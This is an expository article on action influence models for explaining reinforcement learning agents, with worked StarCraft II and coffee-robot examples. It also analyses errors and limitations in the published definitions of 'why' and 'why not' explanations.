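# Action influence models and distal explanations of reinforcement learning agents

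## What the method sets out to explain

An action influence model is a causal graph of an artificial agent's environment that, unlike an ordinary causal graph, labels each arrow with the action that activates it. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) introduced the model in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* so that software could answer the questions "why did you do A?" and "why not B?" about an agent that had learned its behaviour by trial and error. A follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), extended the answers so that they could also name a later action that the present one makes possible.

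*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and divides the methods that explain a single choice by an agent into two groups. Feature-importance methods identify the parts of the current situation that led to the choice, for instance by highlighting pixels on a game screen. Expected-outcome methods justify the choice by what it is likely to bring about. Action influence models belong to the expected-outcome group, in which Saulières lists only five works that use causal models.

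### Agents that learn without a model

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Such a problem is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states the environment can be in, and A is the set of actions open to the agent. For each state s and action a, T gives a probability distribution over the next state. The reward function R assigns a number to taking an action in a state. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. Madumal and colleagues assume finite sets of states and actions, and they describe each state by the values of a list of variables, which later become the nodes of the causal graph.

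A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. The agent's task is to find a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, and methods for doing this are broadly either model-based or model-free. A model-based method uses the transition and reward functions, which lets the agent predict the result of an action before taking it. A model-free method improves the policy directly from experience, without using those functions.

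Q-learning, a common model-free algorithm, shows what goes missing. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. After each step, which yields a reward r and a new state s′, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new state. Suppose the current estimate is 5, the action brings no immediate reward, and the best action in the new state has a value of 10. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 5 + 0.1 × (0 + 9 − 5) = 5.4. The calculation uses the value of the new state but keeps no record of the state itself, so nobody can tell from the new estimate whether the action constructed a building or lost a soldier.

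An agent of this sort can answer the question "why not B?" with "because B had a lower estimated value", which is true but almost useless to someone who wants to know what B would have led to. As Madumal and colleagues point out, a "why not" question is about something that did not happen, and a policy alone contains no information about what would have happened.

A model-free agent does not explicitly learn T and R, but it may still learn something equivalent and so have some grasp of consequences. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a model-free agent trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They found plans in the agent's internal representations and showed, by intervening on those representations, that the plans affected its behaviour. The planning procedure resembled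 a search that runs forward from the start and backward from the goal in parallel. Finding these plans took specialised probes, so an ordinary user with a question could not do it. Madumal and colleagues build a separate causal model alongside the agent rather than looking for one inside it.

### Structural causal models

The method starts from the structural causal model, which Halpern and Pearl (2005) use in *Causes and Explanations* to define what it is for one event to cause another. Factors outside the model determine the values of its exogenous variables. Each endogenous variable gets its value from its own structural equation, which is a function of other variables. The model is a pair (𝒮, F). The signature 𝒮 = (U, V, R) lists the exogenous variables U, the endogenous variables V and the range R of values each variable can take (R does not stand for reward here). F contains one equation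 F_X for every endogenous variable X.

In Halpern and Pearl's first example, either lightning or an arsonist's match could start a forest fire. The endogenous variables are fire (F), lightning (L) and match lit (ML), each 0 or 1. Background conditions such as dry wood and enough oxygen are exogenous. Given these conditions, F = 1 if L = 1 or ML = 1. The equals sign assigns the value on the right to the variable on the left, as in a programming language, so a fire that starts some other way does not produce lightning.

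An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside the model and discards that variable's own equation, leaving the other equations unchanged. If we set L to 0, the equation for fire becomes F = ML. We can then calculate the answer to a counterfactual question. If lightning struck and the arsonist also lit the match, would the forest have burned without the lightning? We keep the background conditions and set L to 0. ML is still 1, so F is 1, and the forest would still have burned. The calculation has a single answer as long as no variable affects itself through a loop, a condition that Halpern and Pearl adopt for most of their paper. Under this condition, we can also draw the model as a graph without cycles, with an arrow from X to Y wherever the equation for Y depends on X.

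Every causal claim of this type is relative to a model. Halpern and Pearl note that C may cause E in one model but not in another that differs only slightly. They consider this an advantage because it turns a dispute about causes into one about which model better represents the world. It also means that if the graph used to explain an agent is wrong, the explanation will be wrong even when it is calculated correctly.

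*Distal Explanations* illustrates these definitions with a coffee-fetching robot, a task from Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt's *Exploiting Structure in Policy Construction*. Six yes-or-no variables describe the state: the robot's location (L), whether the robot is wet (W), whether it has an umbrella (Umb), whether it is raining (Rn), whether the robot has coffee (C) and whether the user has coffee (Usr). The robot can go, buy coffee, get an umbrella and deliver coffee. Its actions can influence every variable except the rain, so the endogenous set is V = {L, W, Umb, C, Usr} and the exogenous set is U = {Rn}. The published example describes the two sets correctly in words but swaps the letters U and V, contradicting the paper's own definition. A reader who follows the symbols would conclude that rain is the only variable that needs an equation.

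The equation in the example also needs correcting. It is written as F_Usr = C + L, but the accompanying text requires both conditions to hold. A plus sign in Boolean algebra normally means "or", so the user would have coffee even if the robot arrived without any. The intended equation is Usr = C AND L, where C = 1 means that the robot has coffee and L = 1 means that it is at the user's location. When both are 1, the user has coffee. If an intervention sets C to 0, Usr becomes 0, which means that the user would have had no coffee if the robot had carried none. The example leaves out a second equation for the rain, which would make the robot wet if it is raining and the robot has no umbrella.

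Even the repaired equation leaves out the robot's action. When the robot is beside the user with a full cup, the user gets the coffee only if the robot performs the action "deliver coffee". Action influence models include actions by attaching them to the causal relations.

### What people want from an explanation

A causal model contains far more information than anyone would want in an explanation, so the method needs a way to select what to include. Its designers drew on psychology and philosophy. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed over 250 publications on how people explain things to one another, and criticized most researchers in explainable AI for relying on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. Miller also co-authored the action influence model, and the survey's findings influenced its design throughout.

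Madumal and colleagues restrict their method to "why" and "why not" questions about actions because people ask these most often, a claim for which they cite a 2009 study by Lim, Dey and Avrahami. According to Miller, even a plain "why" question is usually contrastive, meaning that the person wants to know why P happened rather than some Q they had expected. Miller gives the example "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The reply "because she was hot" works if the person expected her to leave the door closed, but not if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well. A good contrastive answer cites a cause that differs between the two cases, a rule that the philosopher Peter Lipton called the difference condition. The answer can leave out whatever the two cases share, which saves effort.

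People also select which causes to mention when they explain an event. Miller describes a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident, whose causal chain has more than 20 events and 30 causes, all of them relevant. People explaining the accident mention only a handful. On this view, listing the full causal chain is not yet an explanation. Explanations from the action influence model therefore include the two ends of a chain and omit the middle.

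The evidence is mixed on whether goals explain actions better than preconditions do. In one experiment that Miller reports, people explaining why Fred went to a restaurant rated "Fred was hungry" above "Fred had money in his pocket". Madumal and colleagues cite a 1997 paper by McClure and Hilton for the view that the goal matters most in explaining an action, and they use the agent's rewards to represent its goals. But the cited paper's subtitle is "When preconditions are better explanations than goals", and Miller reports that a precondition becomes more important when it was unlikely to hold or when its absence blocked the action. These exceptions matter in a game where many actions only prepare for later ones.

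The method leaves out one of Miller's main findings, that explanations between people are social and that speakers fit them to what the listener already believes. Madumal and colleagues assume they know nothing about the listener, so everyone who asks the same question at the same moment gets the same answer.

Miller also distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. A justification gives reasons why the decision was good, but the agent need not have used those reasons to reach it. Madumal and colleagues aim to explain behaviour from knowledge of how actions influence the environment, which is closer to justification. *Distal Explanations* acknowledges that the original model's equations describe the environment, not the policy, and that its answers therefore show the merits of an action but not what led the agent to choose it.

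### The StarCraft II example

Most of the worked examples come from StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two sides gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other, all in real time. The full game has an enormous number of states and actions, and each player sees only part of the map. Madumal and colleagues cut it down to a one-against-one match with nine state variables and four actions. Madumal (2020), in *Explainable Agency in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gives the full key to the variables:

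| Symbol | Variable | What it means in the game |
|---|---|---|
| W | Worker number | Workers gather resources and put up buildings |
| S | Supply depot number | Depots raise the limit on how many units the agent can have |
| B | Barracks number | Barracks are the buildings that train soldiers |
| E_l | Enemy location | Where the enemy is |
| A_n | Ally unit number | How many soldiers the agent has |
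| A_h | Ally unit health | How much damage they can still take |
| A_l | Ally unit location | Where they are |
| D_u | Destroyed units | Enemy units the agent has destroyed |
| D_b | Destroyed buildings | Enemy buildings the agent has destroyed |

The symbols for the actions are easy to confuse. "Build supply depot" (A_s) makes room for a larger army. "Build barracks" (A_b) adds a place to train soldiers. "Train marine" (A_m), which Madumal's key lists as "train offensive unit", produces one marine, a basic foot soldier. "Attack" (A_a) sends the army against the enemy.

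The agent is rewarded only for destroying enemy units and buildings, so it gets no immediate reward for building a supply depot or a barracks. These buildings lead to reward later, because the agent needs depots to make room for marines and a barracks to train them, and marines destroy the enemy units and buildings. In one example state from Madumal and colleagues, the agent has 12 workers, one supply depot, two barracks and 22 soldiers, and has already destroyed 10 units and 7 buildings. It then builds another depot. An observer might reasonably ask why it did not build a barracks, and the reward at that step would not explain the choice.

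### The order of the work

A person first draws a graph showing which variables affect which others, and through which action. During the agent's training, regression fits equations for these relationships to a record of what the agent did and what happened next. An algorithm then follows the graph from the action being explained to the rewards and turns the result into a sentence. To test whether the fitted equations reflected the agent's behaviour, Madumal and colleagues used them to predict its next action in StarCraft II and five standard test problems.

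*Distal Explanations* then added a decision tree that imitates the agent's choices and a neural network that predicts the later action that the current one enables. Both methods still needed a hand-drawn graph, which Madumal named as a limitation and planned to remove. Yu and colleagues later learned the graph from the agent's own interactions, in work that Saulières dates to 2023. The original method's explanations were tested with 120 people and the distal version's with 90. Larger games and other domains, with many more than nine variables, remain to be explored.

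## Drawing the causal graph and fitting its equations

In an action influence model, the coffee robot's equation, Usr = C AND L, applies only when the robot takes the action "deliver coffee". A variable can have several equations, one for each action that changes it. If the robot could also take the cup back, a second equation would set Usr to 0.

### The formal definition

Madumal and colleagues add the agent's set of actions, 𝒜, to the signature of a structural causal model, which becomes (U, V, R, 𝒜). U, V and R are still the exogenous variables, the endogenous variables and the ranges of values. The action influence model consists of this signature and a set of equations, F. For each endogenous variable X and each action A that influences it, F contains an equation F_{X.A} that describes the effect of applying A on X. The published definition has an equation for each "unique action set"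 that influences a variable, which would allow for actions that work only in combination, but in every example each equation covers a single action.

In the graph, an arrow labelled A runs from Y to X whenever Y is an input to F_{X.A}. An ordinary causal model could instead treat the action as one more variable. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) compares the two designs in the Vacuum world, a textbook environment with two squares and a cleaner that can move left, move right or suck up dirt. If the action is an ordinary variable, it has permanent arrows to the cleaner's position and to the cleanliness of each square. With labelled arrows, the graph shows that only "suck" changes cleanliness and only the two moves change position. The paper describes an action influence model as a collection of structural causal models, one for each action.

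Reward variables are the nodes with no outgoing arrows. This definition depends only on the shape of the graph, not on the reward function, so the designer has to make sure that the two agree. In the coffee example, nothing depends on whether the robot is wet, so wetness has no outgoing arrow and counts as a reward variable. An explanation of the robot's trip through the rain would then present getting wet as part of its goal.

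The software describes an actual moment by setting every variable in the model to its current value in the agent's state, a step Madumal and colleagues call the actual instantiation. The exogenous variables then have nothing left to determine, and the published graphs omit them.

### The StarCraft II graph

The StarCraft II graph has nine variables and twelve arrows.

| Action | Arrows | Equations |
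|---|---|---|
| Build supply depot (A_s) | W → S | F_{S.A_s}(W) |
| Build barracks (A_b) | W → B | F_{B.A_b}(W) |
| Train marine (A_m) | S → A_n and B → A_n | F_{A_n.A_m}(S, B) |
| Attack (A_a) | A_n, A_h, A_l and E_l → D_u; the same four → D_b | F_{D_u.A_a}(A_n, A_h, A_l, E_l) and F_{D_b.A_a}(A_n, A_h, A_l, E_l) |

Madumal and colleagues write out the equations for S and A_n. The other three equations are based on the natural reading of the diagram, which has one "build barracks" label and eight "attack" labels.

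The first row means that the number of supply depots depends on the number of workers when the agent builds a depot. The third row means that the number of soldiers depends on both depots and barracks, but only when the agent trains a marine. When the agent attacks, the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed (D_u and D_b) depend on how many soldiers it has, their health, their location and the enemy's location. D_u and D_b have no outgoing arrows, so they are the reward variables, and here they match what the agent is rewarded for.

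On this reading the graph needs five equations. Yu and colleagues count one for every combination of action and variable, which would make 4 × 9 = 36, but most of those would only record that an action does not change a variable. Four variables (workers, soldiers' health and the two locations) have no incoming arrows and so no equations. Strictly, the definition of a structural causal model would make them exogenous. The software can still describe their present values, which it reads from the game, but the model cannot calculate how any of them would change. No "attack" arrow leads to the number of soldiers or their health, although attacking puts both at risk. An explanation from this graph can therefore include the expected gains of an attack but not the expected losses of soldiers or health.

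### What the designer supplies

The designer chooses the variables, decides which pairs to connect, sets the direction of each arrow and labels it with an action.

In the 2019 version of their paper, Madumal and colleagues assume that someone has already supplied the graph, and the software learns only the numbers in the equations. The abstract is easy to misread on this point because they write there that their approach "learns a structural causal model during reinforcement learning". If each StarCraft II variable is a single number and every equation is linear, there are 17 numbers to learn: 12 coefficients, one for each arrow, and five constants.

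Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, infer the arrows from data instead, as do Yu and colleagues.

### Fitting an equation from stored experience

At each time step during training, the software stores a record (s, a, r, s′) of the state, action, reward and next state. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already keep such records in a replay buffer so that the agent can learn from them more than once. The software draws small batches uniformly at random from the buffer and, for each record, updates only the equations for the action taken. Each equation predicts a value in s′ from inputs in s, so the regression does not use the reward.

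Madumal and colleagues allow any regression method and tried three: linear regression, decision trees, and a multi-layer perceptron (a simple neural network). All three were quick to fit for StarCraft II, where the reported training times over 100 episodes were 0.144 seconds for linear regression, 0.025 for decision trees and 3.33 for the neural network.

The following records are invented to show how the software would fit F_{S.A_s}(W), the equation for supply depots.

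| Record | Action | Workers before | Depots before | Depots after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build supply depot | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Build supply depot | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Train marine | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Build supply depot | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | Build supply depot | 16 | 3 | 4 |

Record 3 belongs to a different action, so the software skips it. The other four have an average of 12 workers before the action and 3 depots after it. To find the slope of the best-fitting line, we multiply each record's deviation from the first average by its deviation from the second, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared deviations in workers:

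slope = [(−4)(−1) + (−2)(−1) + (2)(1) + (4)(1)] / (16 + 4 + 4 + 16) = 12 / 40 = 0.3

The line has to pass through the two averages, so the constant is 3 − 0.3 × 12 = −0.6. The fitted equation is S = 0.3W − 0.6.

Suppose the agent has 12 workers and one depot and builds another depot. It will then have two depots, but the equation gives 0.3 × 12 − 0.6 = 3 because its only input is the number of workers. In all four records, the action increases the number of depots by one, but the equation cannot use this pattern because a structural equation for S cannot take S itself as an input. The regression estimates how many depots the agent typically has just after building one, given its number of workers. This affects the answers to "why not" questions, which compare the current values of variables with values calculated from these equations.

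Fitting a separate equation for each action also uses the data inefficiently. The 2019 version used batches of 5,000 steps, so if the agent builds a barracks on 2% of its steps, a batch contains only 100 records for that equation. Yu and colleagues make this objection and add that the approach cannot work for infinitely many actions, such as the forces a robot could apply at a joint. A third difficulty is that effects can be delayed. A depot takes time to build, and if the next record comes before it is finished, the action appears in the data to have no effect.

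### How the graph and the equations can fail

The StarCraft II graph has no variable for minerals, the resource spent on buildings and soldiers. An agent may build a depot because it does not yet have enough minerals for a barracks, but explanations generated from this graph cannot include that reason. The number of workers is a partial proxy for minerals, since workers gather them, but an agent with many workers may have just spent all its minerals.

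Leaving out a variable can also distort the equations that remain. Zhang and colleagues explain that if a third variable, called a confounder, affects both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, the estimated effect may be biased. Time is a likely confounder here, because the agent tends to have more workers and more depots as a match goes on. The regression above would still estimate 0.3 of a depot per extra worker even if one worker were enough to build them all and the rest made no difference.

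The graph is also missing at least one arrow. In StarCraft II, a player cannot build a first barracks without a supply depot, so an arrow should run from S to B. But Madumal and colleagues trace a chain from "build supply depot" that goes directly from depots to soldiers and then to the two reward variables. Early in a match, the best answer to "why build a depot?" may be that the agent needs one before it can build a barracks, and this graph cannot produce that answer. In *Distal Explanations*, a participant asked to explain the agent's behaviour in their own words wrote that it should build depots before a barracks.

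A reversed arrow is harder to notice, because regression fits equally well in both directions. Using the same four records to predict workers from depots gives W = 3S + 3, and both lines account for 90% of the variation in the variable they predict. But reversing the arrow from workers to depots would change the explanations, because the software follows the arrows from an action to the rewards. Building a depot would then appear to be a way of getting more workers.

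In this game, that reversed arrow would be partly right. Workers build depots, and depots raise the limit on units, which include workers. Fighting has a similar loop, since healthier soldiers destroy more of the enemy and a weaker enemy does them less damage. An acyclic graph can hold only one direction of each loop. If the designer kept the effect of a weaker enemy on soldiers' health, D_u would have an outgoing arrow and, by the definition, would no longer be a reward variable.

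Yu and colleagues avoid loops by giving each variable two nodes, one for the current step and one for the next. All arrows run from the current step to the next, so workers and depots can each affect the other one step later. The number of depots can also depend on its own previous value, which would have solved the problem in the worked example. However, one copy of the graph covers only one step, so tracing an action to a distant reward requires linking many copies.

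Some actions do not have one clear effect. "Build barracks" changes one variable, but "attack" labels eight of the twelve arrows and can mean moving across the map, fighting soldiers or destroying a building. Zhang and colleagues object to labelling arrows with actions in games where a player controls many units. These units usually have fixed abilities, so an arrow from attacking units to the enemy base is present whenever they attack the base. Viewers can already see this and learn nothing from it about the player's strategy. The objection is strongest for "attack" and weaker for the arrows from depots and barracks to soldiers, because a viewer who does not know the game might miss those connections.

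The last choice is the form of the equations. The 2019 version used linear regression, which the paper acknowledged was a strong assumption for StarCraft II. A linear equation for the number of marines adds separate contributions from depots and barracks, but an agent with no barracks cannot train marines however many depots it has.

Location causes a more basic problem, because an attack works when the army is close to the enemy, and a linear equation in their positions cannot represent this. Suppose positions lie along a line. The army and the enemy are together if both are at 10 or both are at 50, and apart if one is at 10 and the other at 50. A linear equation's predictions for the two cases where they are together add up to the same total as its predictions for the two where they are apart, so it cannot predict more destruction in both of the first two cases than in both of the others.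 Decision trees and neural networks can represent such relationships, given enough data. Yet in StarCraft II the linear equations predicted the agent's next action slightly better than either, so success on that test does not show that an equation has the right form.

### Can data check the arrows?

Madumal and colleagues defend drawing the graph by hand. They argue that the direction of causal relationships is much easier to specify than the full dynamics of the environment, and that the graph can be tested against data.

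Drawing the graph by hand is reasonable for a small problem. Nine variables allow 72 possible arrows, or 288 if each can carry any of four action labels. Someone who knows the game can dismiss most of them immediately because, for example, building a barracks does not move the enemy. Even with nine variables, though, the designers left out the arrow from depots to barracks. The number of possibilities also grows quickly, reaching 3,800 with 20 variables and 10 actions. MicroRTS, the simplified strategy game that Zhang and colleagues use, describes each position with 16 × 16 × 27 = 6,912 numbers, and nobody could draw a graph of those by hand. Zhang and colleagues had experts first choose a short list of summary variables, such as the number of barracks on each side.

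The second part is true only under certain conditions. The paper evaluated how well the equations predicted the agent's next action, which does not test the direction of the arrows. *Learning by Doing* (2024), a paper on causal discovery in reinforcement learning, uses a principle that could test it directly. An action applied to a variable can change that variable and anything downstream of it, but nothing upstream. If the arrow from workers to depots is right and there is no loop, building a depot should not change the number of workers. We could compare the number of workers some time after the agent builds a depot with the number after it does something else in a similar state. A consistent difference would count against the graph. We might well find one in StarCraft II, because a new depot makes room for more workers.

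Such a comparison works only if the states are similar, and the agent's own choices make this difficult. An agent that has learned to build depots when it is close to the unit limit will build them when it could not have added workers anyway. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, a paper on explaining why an agent succeeds or fails overall, addresses this problem by randomly perturbing the agent's actions while it runs and measuring the effect on the total reward. The same method could test individual arrows, because a depot built at random does not depend on how close the agent was to the limit. Records from early in training may contain many near-random actions, since agents usually explore before they settle on a policy, but drawing records evenly from the whole buffer mixes these with later, deliberate choices.

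Random actions could expose the missing arrow by showing that building a depot affects the number of barracks, but they would not reveal every mistake in the graph. For example, they could not show that minerals matter if nobody had recorded them.

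## Answering "why" and "why not" questions

The software can use a graph and fitted equations to answer "why A?" and "why not A?" about any of the agent's actions. Madumal and colleagues define the answers to "why" questions in Definitions 3 and 4 of the published paper, and the answers to "why not" questions in Definitions 5 and 6.

### From an action to its rewards

Definition 3 describes a complete explanan (an explanan is the set of causes that an explanation offers). For an action a in the current state s, it is the tuple

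(X_r = x_r, X_h = x_h, X_i = x_i) under M_{V←s}

M_{V←s} is the actual instantiation. X_h is the head node, the variable that the action changes first. X_r contains the reward variables at the end of the chain, and X_i contains the variables in between. The lower-case letters are the variables' current values. The complete explanan is the causal chain from the action to every reward it could lead to.

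The software extracts this chain with a depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before going back to try another. For "why build a supply depot?", the search runs as follows:

1. The only arrow labelled "build supply depot" runs from workers to depots, so the head node is S.
2. One arrow leaves S. It leads to the number of soldiers, A_n.
3. Two arrows leave A_n. The search takes the one to destroyed units, D_u, which is a reward variable.
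4. The search goes back to A_n and takes the other arrow, to destroyed buildings, D_b. This is also a reward variable. No arrows remain, so the search ends.

In the paper's example state, W = 12, S = 1, B = 2, A_n = 22, D_u = 10 and D_b = 7. The complete explanan is therefore X_h = [S = 1], X_i = [A_n = 22] and X_r = [D_u = 10, D_b = 7].

These are the values at the moment of the question. The tuple includes the 22 soldiers the agent already has, but not how many more a new depot would make possible. It also omits two actions that the agent must take later for a new depot to lead to reward. The search checks only the label on the first arrow, so it misses "train marine", which labels the arrow from depots to soldiers, and "attack", which labels the arrows from soldiers to the rewards.

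### Keeping the ends of the chain

A complete explanan from a large graph could overwhelm the listener, so Definition 4 shortens it. A minimally complete explanation is the tuple

(X_r = x_r, X_h = x_h, X_p = x_p)

The rewards and the head node are the same as before. X_p replaces X_i and contains only the variables in the causal chain that come immediately before a reward variable. In the StarCraft II graph, destroyed units have four direct causes, but only the number of soldiers lies on the path from depots. Madumal and colleagues did not restrict X_p to the causal chain in an earlier version, which would have added the soldiers' health and both armies' locations to an explanation of why the agent built a depot.

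The rewards stand for the agent's goals, but a reward is only a number, so the explanation uses the variables just before the rewards as a goal that a person can understand. That goal gives only a long-term motive, so the explanation also includes the head node as the immediate reason for the action.

For the supply depot, the minimally complete explanation is the same as the complete one, because the only variable between depots and the rewards is also the one just before the rewards. In fact, Definition 4 removes nothing for any of the four actions:

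| Question | Head node | Just before the rewards | Rewards | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why build a supply depot? | S | A_n | D_u, D_b | Nothing |
| Why build a barracks? | B | A_n | D_u, D_b | Nothing |
| Why train a marine? | A_n | A_n | D_u, D_b | Nothing |
| Why attack? | D_u, D_b | None | D_u, D_b | Nothing |

The main example therefore cannot show whether dropping the middle of a chain is a good idea. In the last row, attacking changes the reward variables directly, so the answer is circular: the agent attacks to destroy more units because its goal is to destroy more units.

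A template turns the tuple into a sentence. In the published "why not" example, the template has three slots: *it is more desirable to do [action], to have more [variables], as the goal is to have more [reward variables]*. The paper gives no sentence for "why build a supply depot?", but the same template would produce roughly "Because it is more desirable to build a supply depot, to have more supply depots and soldiers, as the goal is to have more destroyed units and buildings."

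The word "more" comes from the template, since a "why" tuple contains only current values and no direction of change. The wording works in StarCraft II because the agent benefits from more of every variable on these chains. For a variable such as fuel used or damage taken, the designer would need different wording.

### Simulating the action not taken

To answer "why not build a barracks?", the software needs a second chain, for something that did not happen. Madumal and colleagues call the rejected action B, which is also their symbol for the number of barracks, so a lower-case b is clearer. Definition 5 describes the counterfactual instantiation for b as the model

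M_{Z←S_Z}

Z contains the current values of the variables that feed into action b and new values for those that follow from b along its causal chain. The software calculates the new values one after another with the structural equations. The paper describes Z as the "optimal" conditions, according to the model, under which the agent would choose b.

Definition 6 then compares the two chains. Let X = x be the minimally complete explanation for the action that the agent took, under the current values. Let Y = y be the one for b, under the counterfactual values. A minimally complete contrastive explanation is the tuple

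(X′ = x′, Y′ = y′, X_r = x_r)

where X′ is the largest set of variables in X for which

(X′ = x′) ∩ (Y′ = y′) ≠ ∅

and X_r contains the rewards of the action taken. The paper explains this in words as keeping only what differs between the actual case and the counterfactual one.

In the published example, the agent has built a supply depot and the user asks why it did not build a barracks. The chain for the action taken is S → A_n → [D_u, D_b], and the chain for the alternative is B → A_n → [D_u, D_b]. Madumal and colleagues give a counterfactual instantiation in which S, the number of depots, is 3 and every other value is unchanged. The contrastive explanation is therefore ([S = 1], [S = 3], [D_u = 10, D_b = 7]). The template turns this into the answer that building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

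### Where the example departs from the definitions

The formula in Definition 6 uses "≠ ∅" where it should use "= ∅". As written, it requires the two sides of the intersection (∩) to share at least one variable-and-value pair. In the example they share three: A_n = 22, D_u = 10 and D_b = 7. The largest qualifying set therefore contains all four variables. If every value differed, no set would qualify and there would be no explanation. The published answer, which contains only S, does not satisfy the formula because S = 1 and S = 3 are different pairs.

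Madumal and colleagues cite Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) for their difference condition, but Miller requires the intersection to be empty. In his example, a program classifies an image as a bee and not a fly. A good explanation mentions the bee's stinger and four wings, since a fly has two wings and no stinger, but not the six legs that both insects have. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (McAreavey and Liu, 2023) writes the condition as x_i ≠ x_i′ for every variable X_i in the explanation, which is harder to get wrong. With this correction, A_n, D_u and D_b drop out of the barracks example and S remains, as published.

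Correcting the sign does not explain why S changed. The table compares the published values with those that Definition 5 should produce for "build barracks".

| Variable | Current value | Under Definition 5 | Published counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 12 | 12, because it feeds into the action | 12 |
| S | 1 | 1, because the action does not affect it | 3 |
| B | 2 | F_{B.A_b}(12) | 2 |
| A_n | 22 | F_{A_n.A_m}(1, new B) | 22 |
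| D_u | 10 | Calculated from the new A_n | 10 |
| D_b | 7 | Calculated from the new A_n | 7 |

Definition 5 does not cover depots because they are neither an input to "build barracks" nor a result of it. But the equation for soldiers needs a number of depots, and the natural choice is the current number. The definition requires the four variables on the barracks chain to change, but in the published values they stay the same, and the number of depots changes when it should not.

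None of the equations for the barracks chain calculates S, so they could not have returned S = 3, whatever their coefficients. It is barely possible that they returned 2, 22, 10 and 7 by chance.

### What "optimal" has to mean

The model's only equation for S is for the action that the agent took. The example works if F_{S.A_s}(12) = 3, meaning that the model predicts three depots when an agent with 12 workers builds one. In that case, 3 is the target, and the agent builds a depot because its current number is two short of it.

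Other parts of the work support this reading. Madumal and colleagues remark that the example needs the "optimal/maximum value" of S at that moment, and their method for predicting the agent's next action uses a similar gap. The earlier version also chose among several possible explanations by taking the one with the largest total difference between current and optimal values, on the grounds that it would surprise the listener most. The published version omits this rule, which would have favoured variables with large numbers. For example, a gap of ten soldiers would outweigh a gap of two barracks, even if the barracks mattered more.

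But the regression estimates a typical number of depots, which may not be the best number. To treat the estimate as a target, we have to assume that the agent usually had a good number of depots after building one. This is doubtful for records from early training, when the agent had not yet learned to play well. We also have to assume that a shortfall is a reason to act. With the equation from the invented records earlier, S = 0.3W − 0.6, an agent with 12 workers and four depots is already one above its target of 3. If it built a fifth, the template would still produce the explanation that it wanted more depots.

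Another problem with this reading is that the calculation no longer involves the rejected action, so it answers a "why" question instead of the "why not" question the user asked. If the user had asked "why not attack?" or "why not train a marine?", the current value of S would still be 1, the target would still be 3, and the answer would be the same.

A more generous interpretation is that all the unchanged values in the example are targets too. The agent would then have exactly the target number of barracks, which would be a good reason not to build another. The earlier version gave this kind of reason in its example, where the agent trained marines and the user asked why it did not build a barracks. The answer began by stating that the number of barracks was 2, "which is optimal". The published answer gives no such reason, so a listener would have to guess that the agent had enough barracks.

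*Distal Explanations* does not settle the matter. Its definition of a counterfactual instantiation omits the instruction to simulate forward and refers only to values that the rejected action could have produced. Its answer to "why not build a barracks?" contrasts the number of barracks, using a value from a decision tree.

### A comparison that follows the definitions

Yu and colleagues restate the contrastive definition in a way that avoids most of these problems. They compare the sequence of steps that followed the agent's action with a simulated sequence in which the agent takes the alternative action and then follows its usual policy. The explanation includes any variable that appears in only one of the two sequences, or in both with different values.

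Including variables that appear in only one chain matters here because depots are only on one chain and barracks only on the other. A rule that compared only the values of shared variables would discard the most obvious difference between the two actions. An example from philosophy supports including them. Miller reports that David Lewis explained why he visited Melbourne and not Oxford in 1979 by saying that Monash University had invited him. The invitation would presumably have had no part in the history of a trip to Oxford.

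Yu and colleagues also make the comparison fairer by following both actions over the same number of steps. Definition 6 compares present values for the action taken with simulated future values for the alternative, so some differences may arise only because the alternative's values come from a later time.

We can apply the same idea to the barracks question with some invented equations. Suppose that S = 0.3W − 0.6 after building a depot, B = 0.25W after building a barracks, and A_n = 2 + 4S + 6B after training marines. Starting from the example state:

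- If the agent builds a depot, S = 3 and B stays at 2, so A_n = 2 + 12 + 12 = 26.
- If it builds a barracks, B = 3 and S stays at 1, so A_n = 2 + 4 + 18 = 24.

The answer to "why not build a barracks?" would then be that the agent needs soldiers to destroy the enemy, and building a depot should lead to 26 soldiers, but building a barracks to only 24. This answer depends on both actions, so it would change if the user asked about an action other than building a barracks.

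The comparison could also favour the action that the agent rejected, which would mean that either the agent made a mistake or the model is wrong. If each barracks added 10 soldiers instead of 6, for example, the depot would lead to 34 and the barracks to 36. The published template would not show this, since it describes the agent's action as "more desirable" whatever the numbers are. In the published example, the reward values are 10 and 7 for both actions, so they don't support the claim that a depot was the better choice.

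Miller's difference condition compares causes of an outcome. The stinger, for example, is part of what makes the program answer "bee". Even when corrected, the comparison of action influence chains is between variables that are expected effects of the agent's action, so a difference between them can justify the choice but need not have caused it.

### When the listener needs the middle

If the designer added the missing arrow from S to B in the StarCraft II graph, Definition 4 would begin to remove steps. The new path would be S → B → A_n → [D_u, D_b], and Definition 4 would omit B because it is neither the head node nor immediately before a reward. The explanation would still not mention that an early depot allows the agent to build a barracks, even though the graph would now include this relationship.

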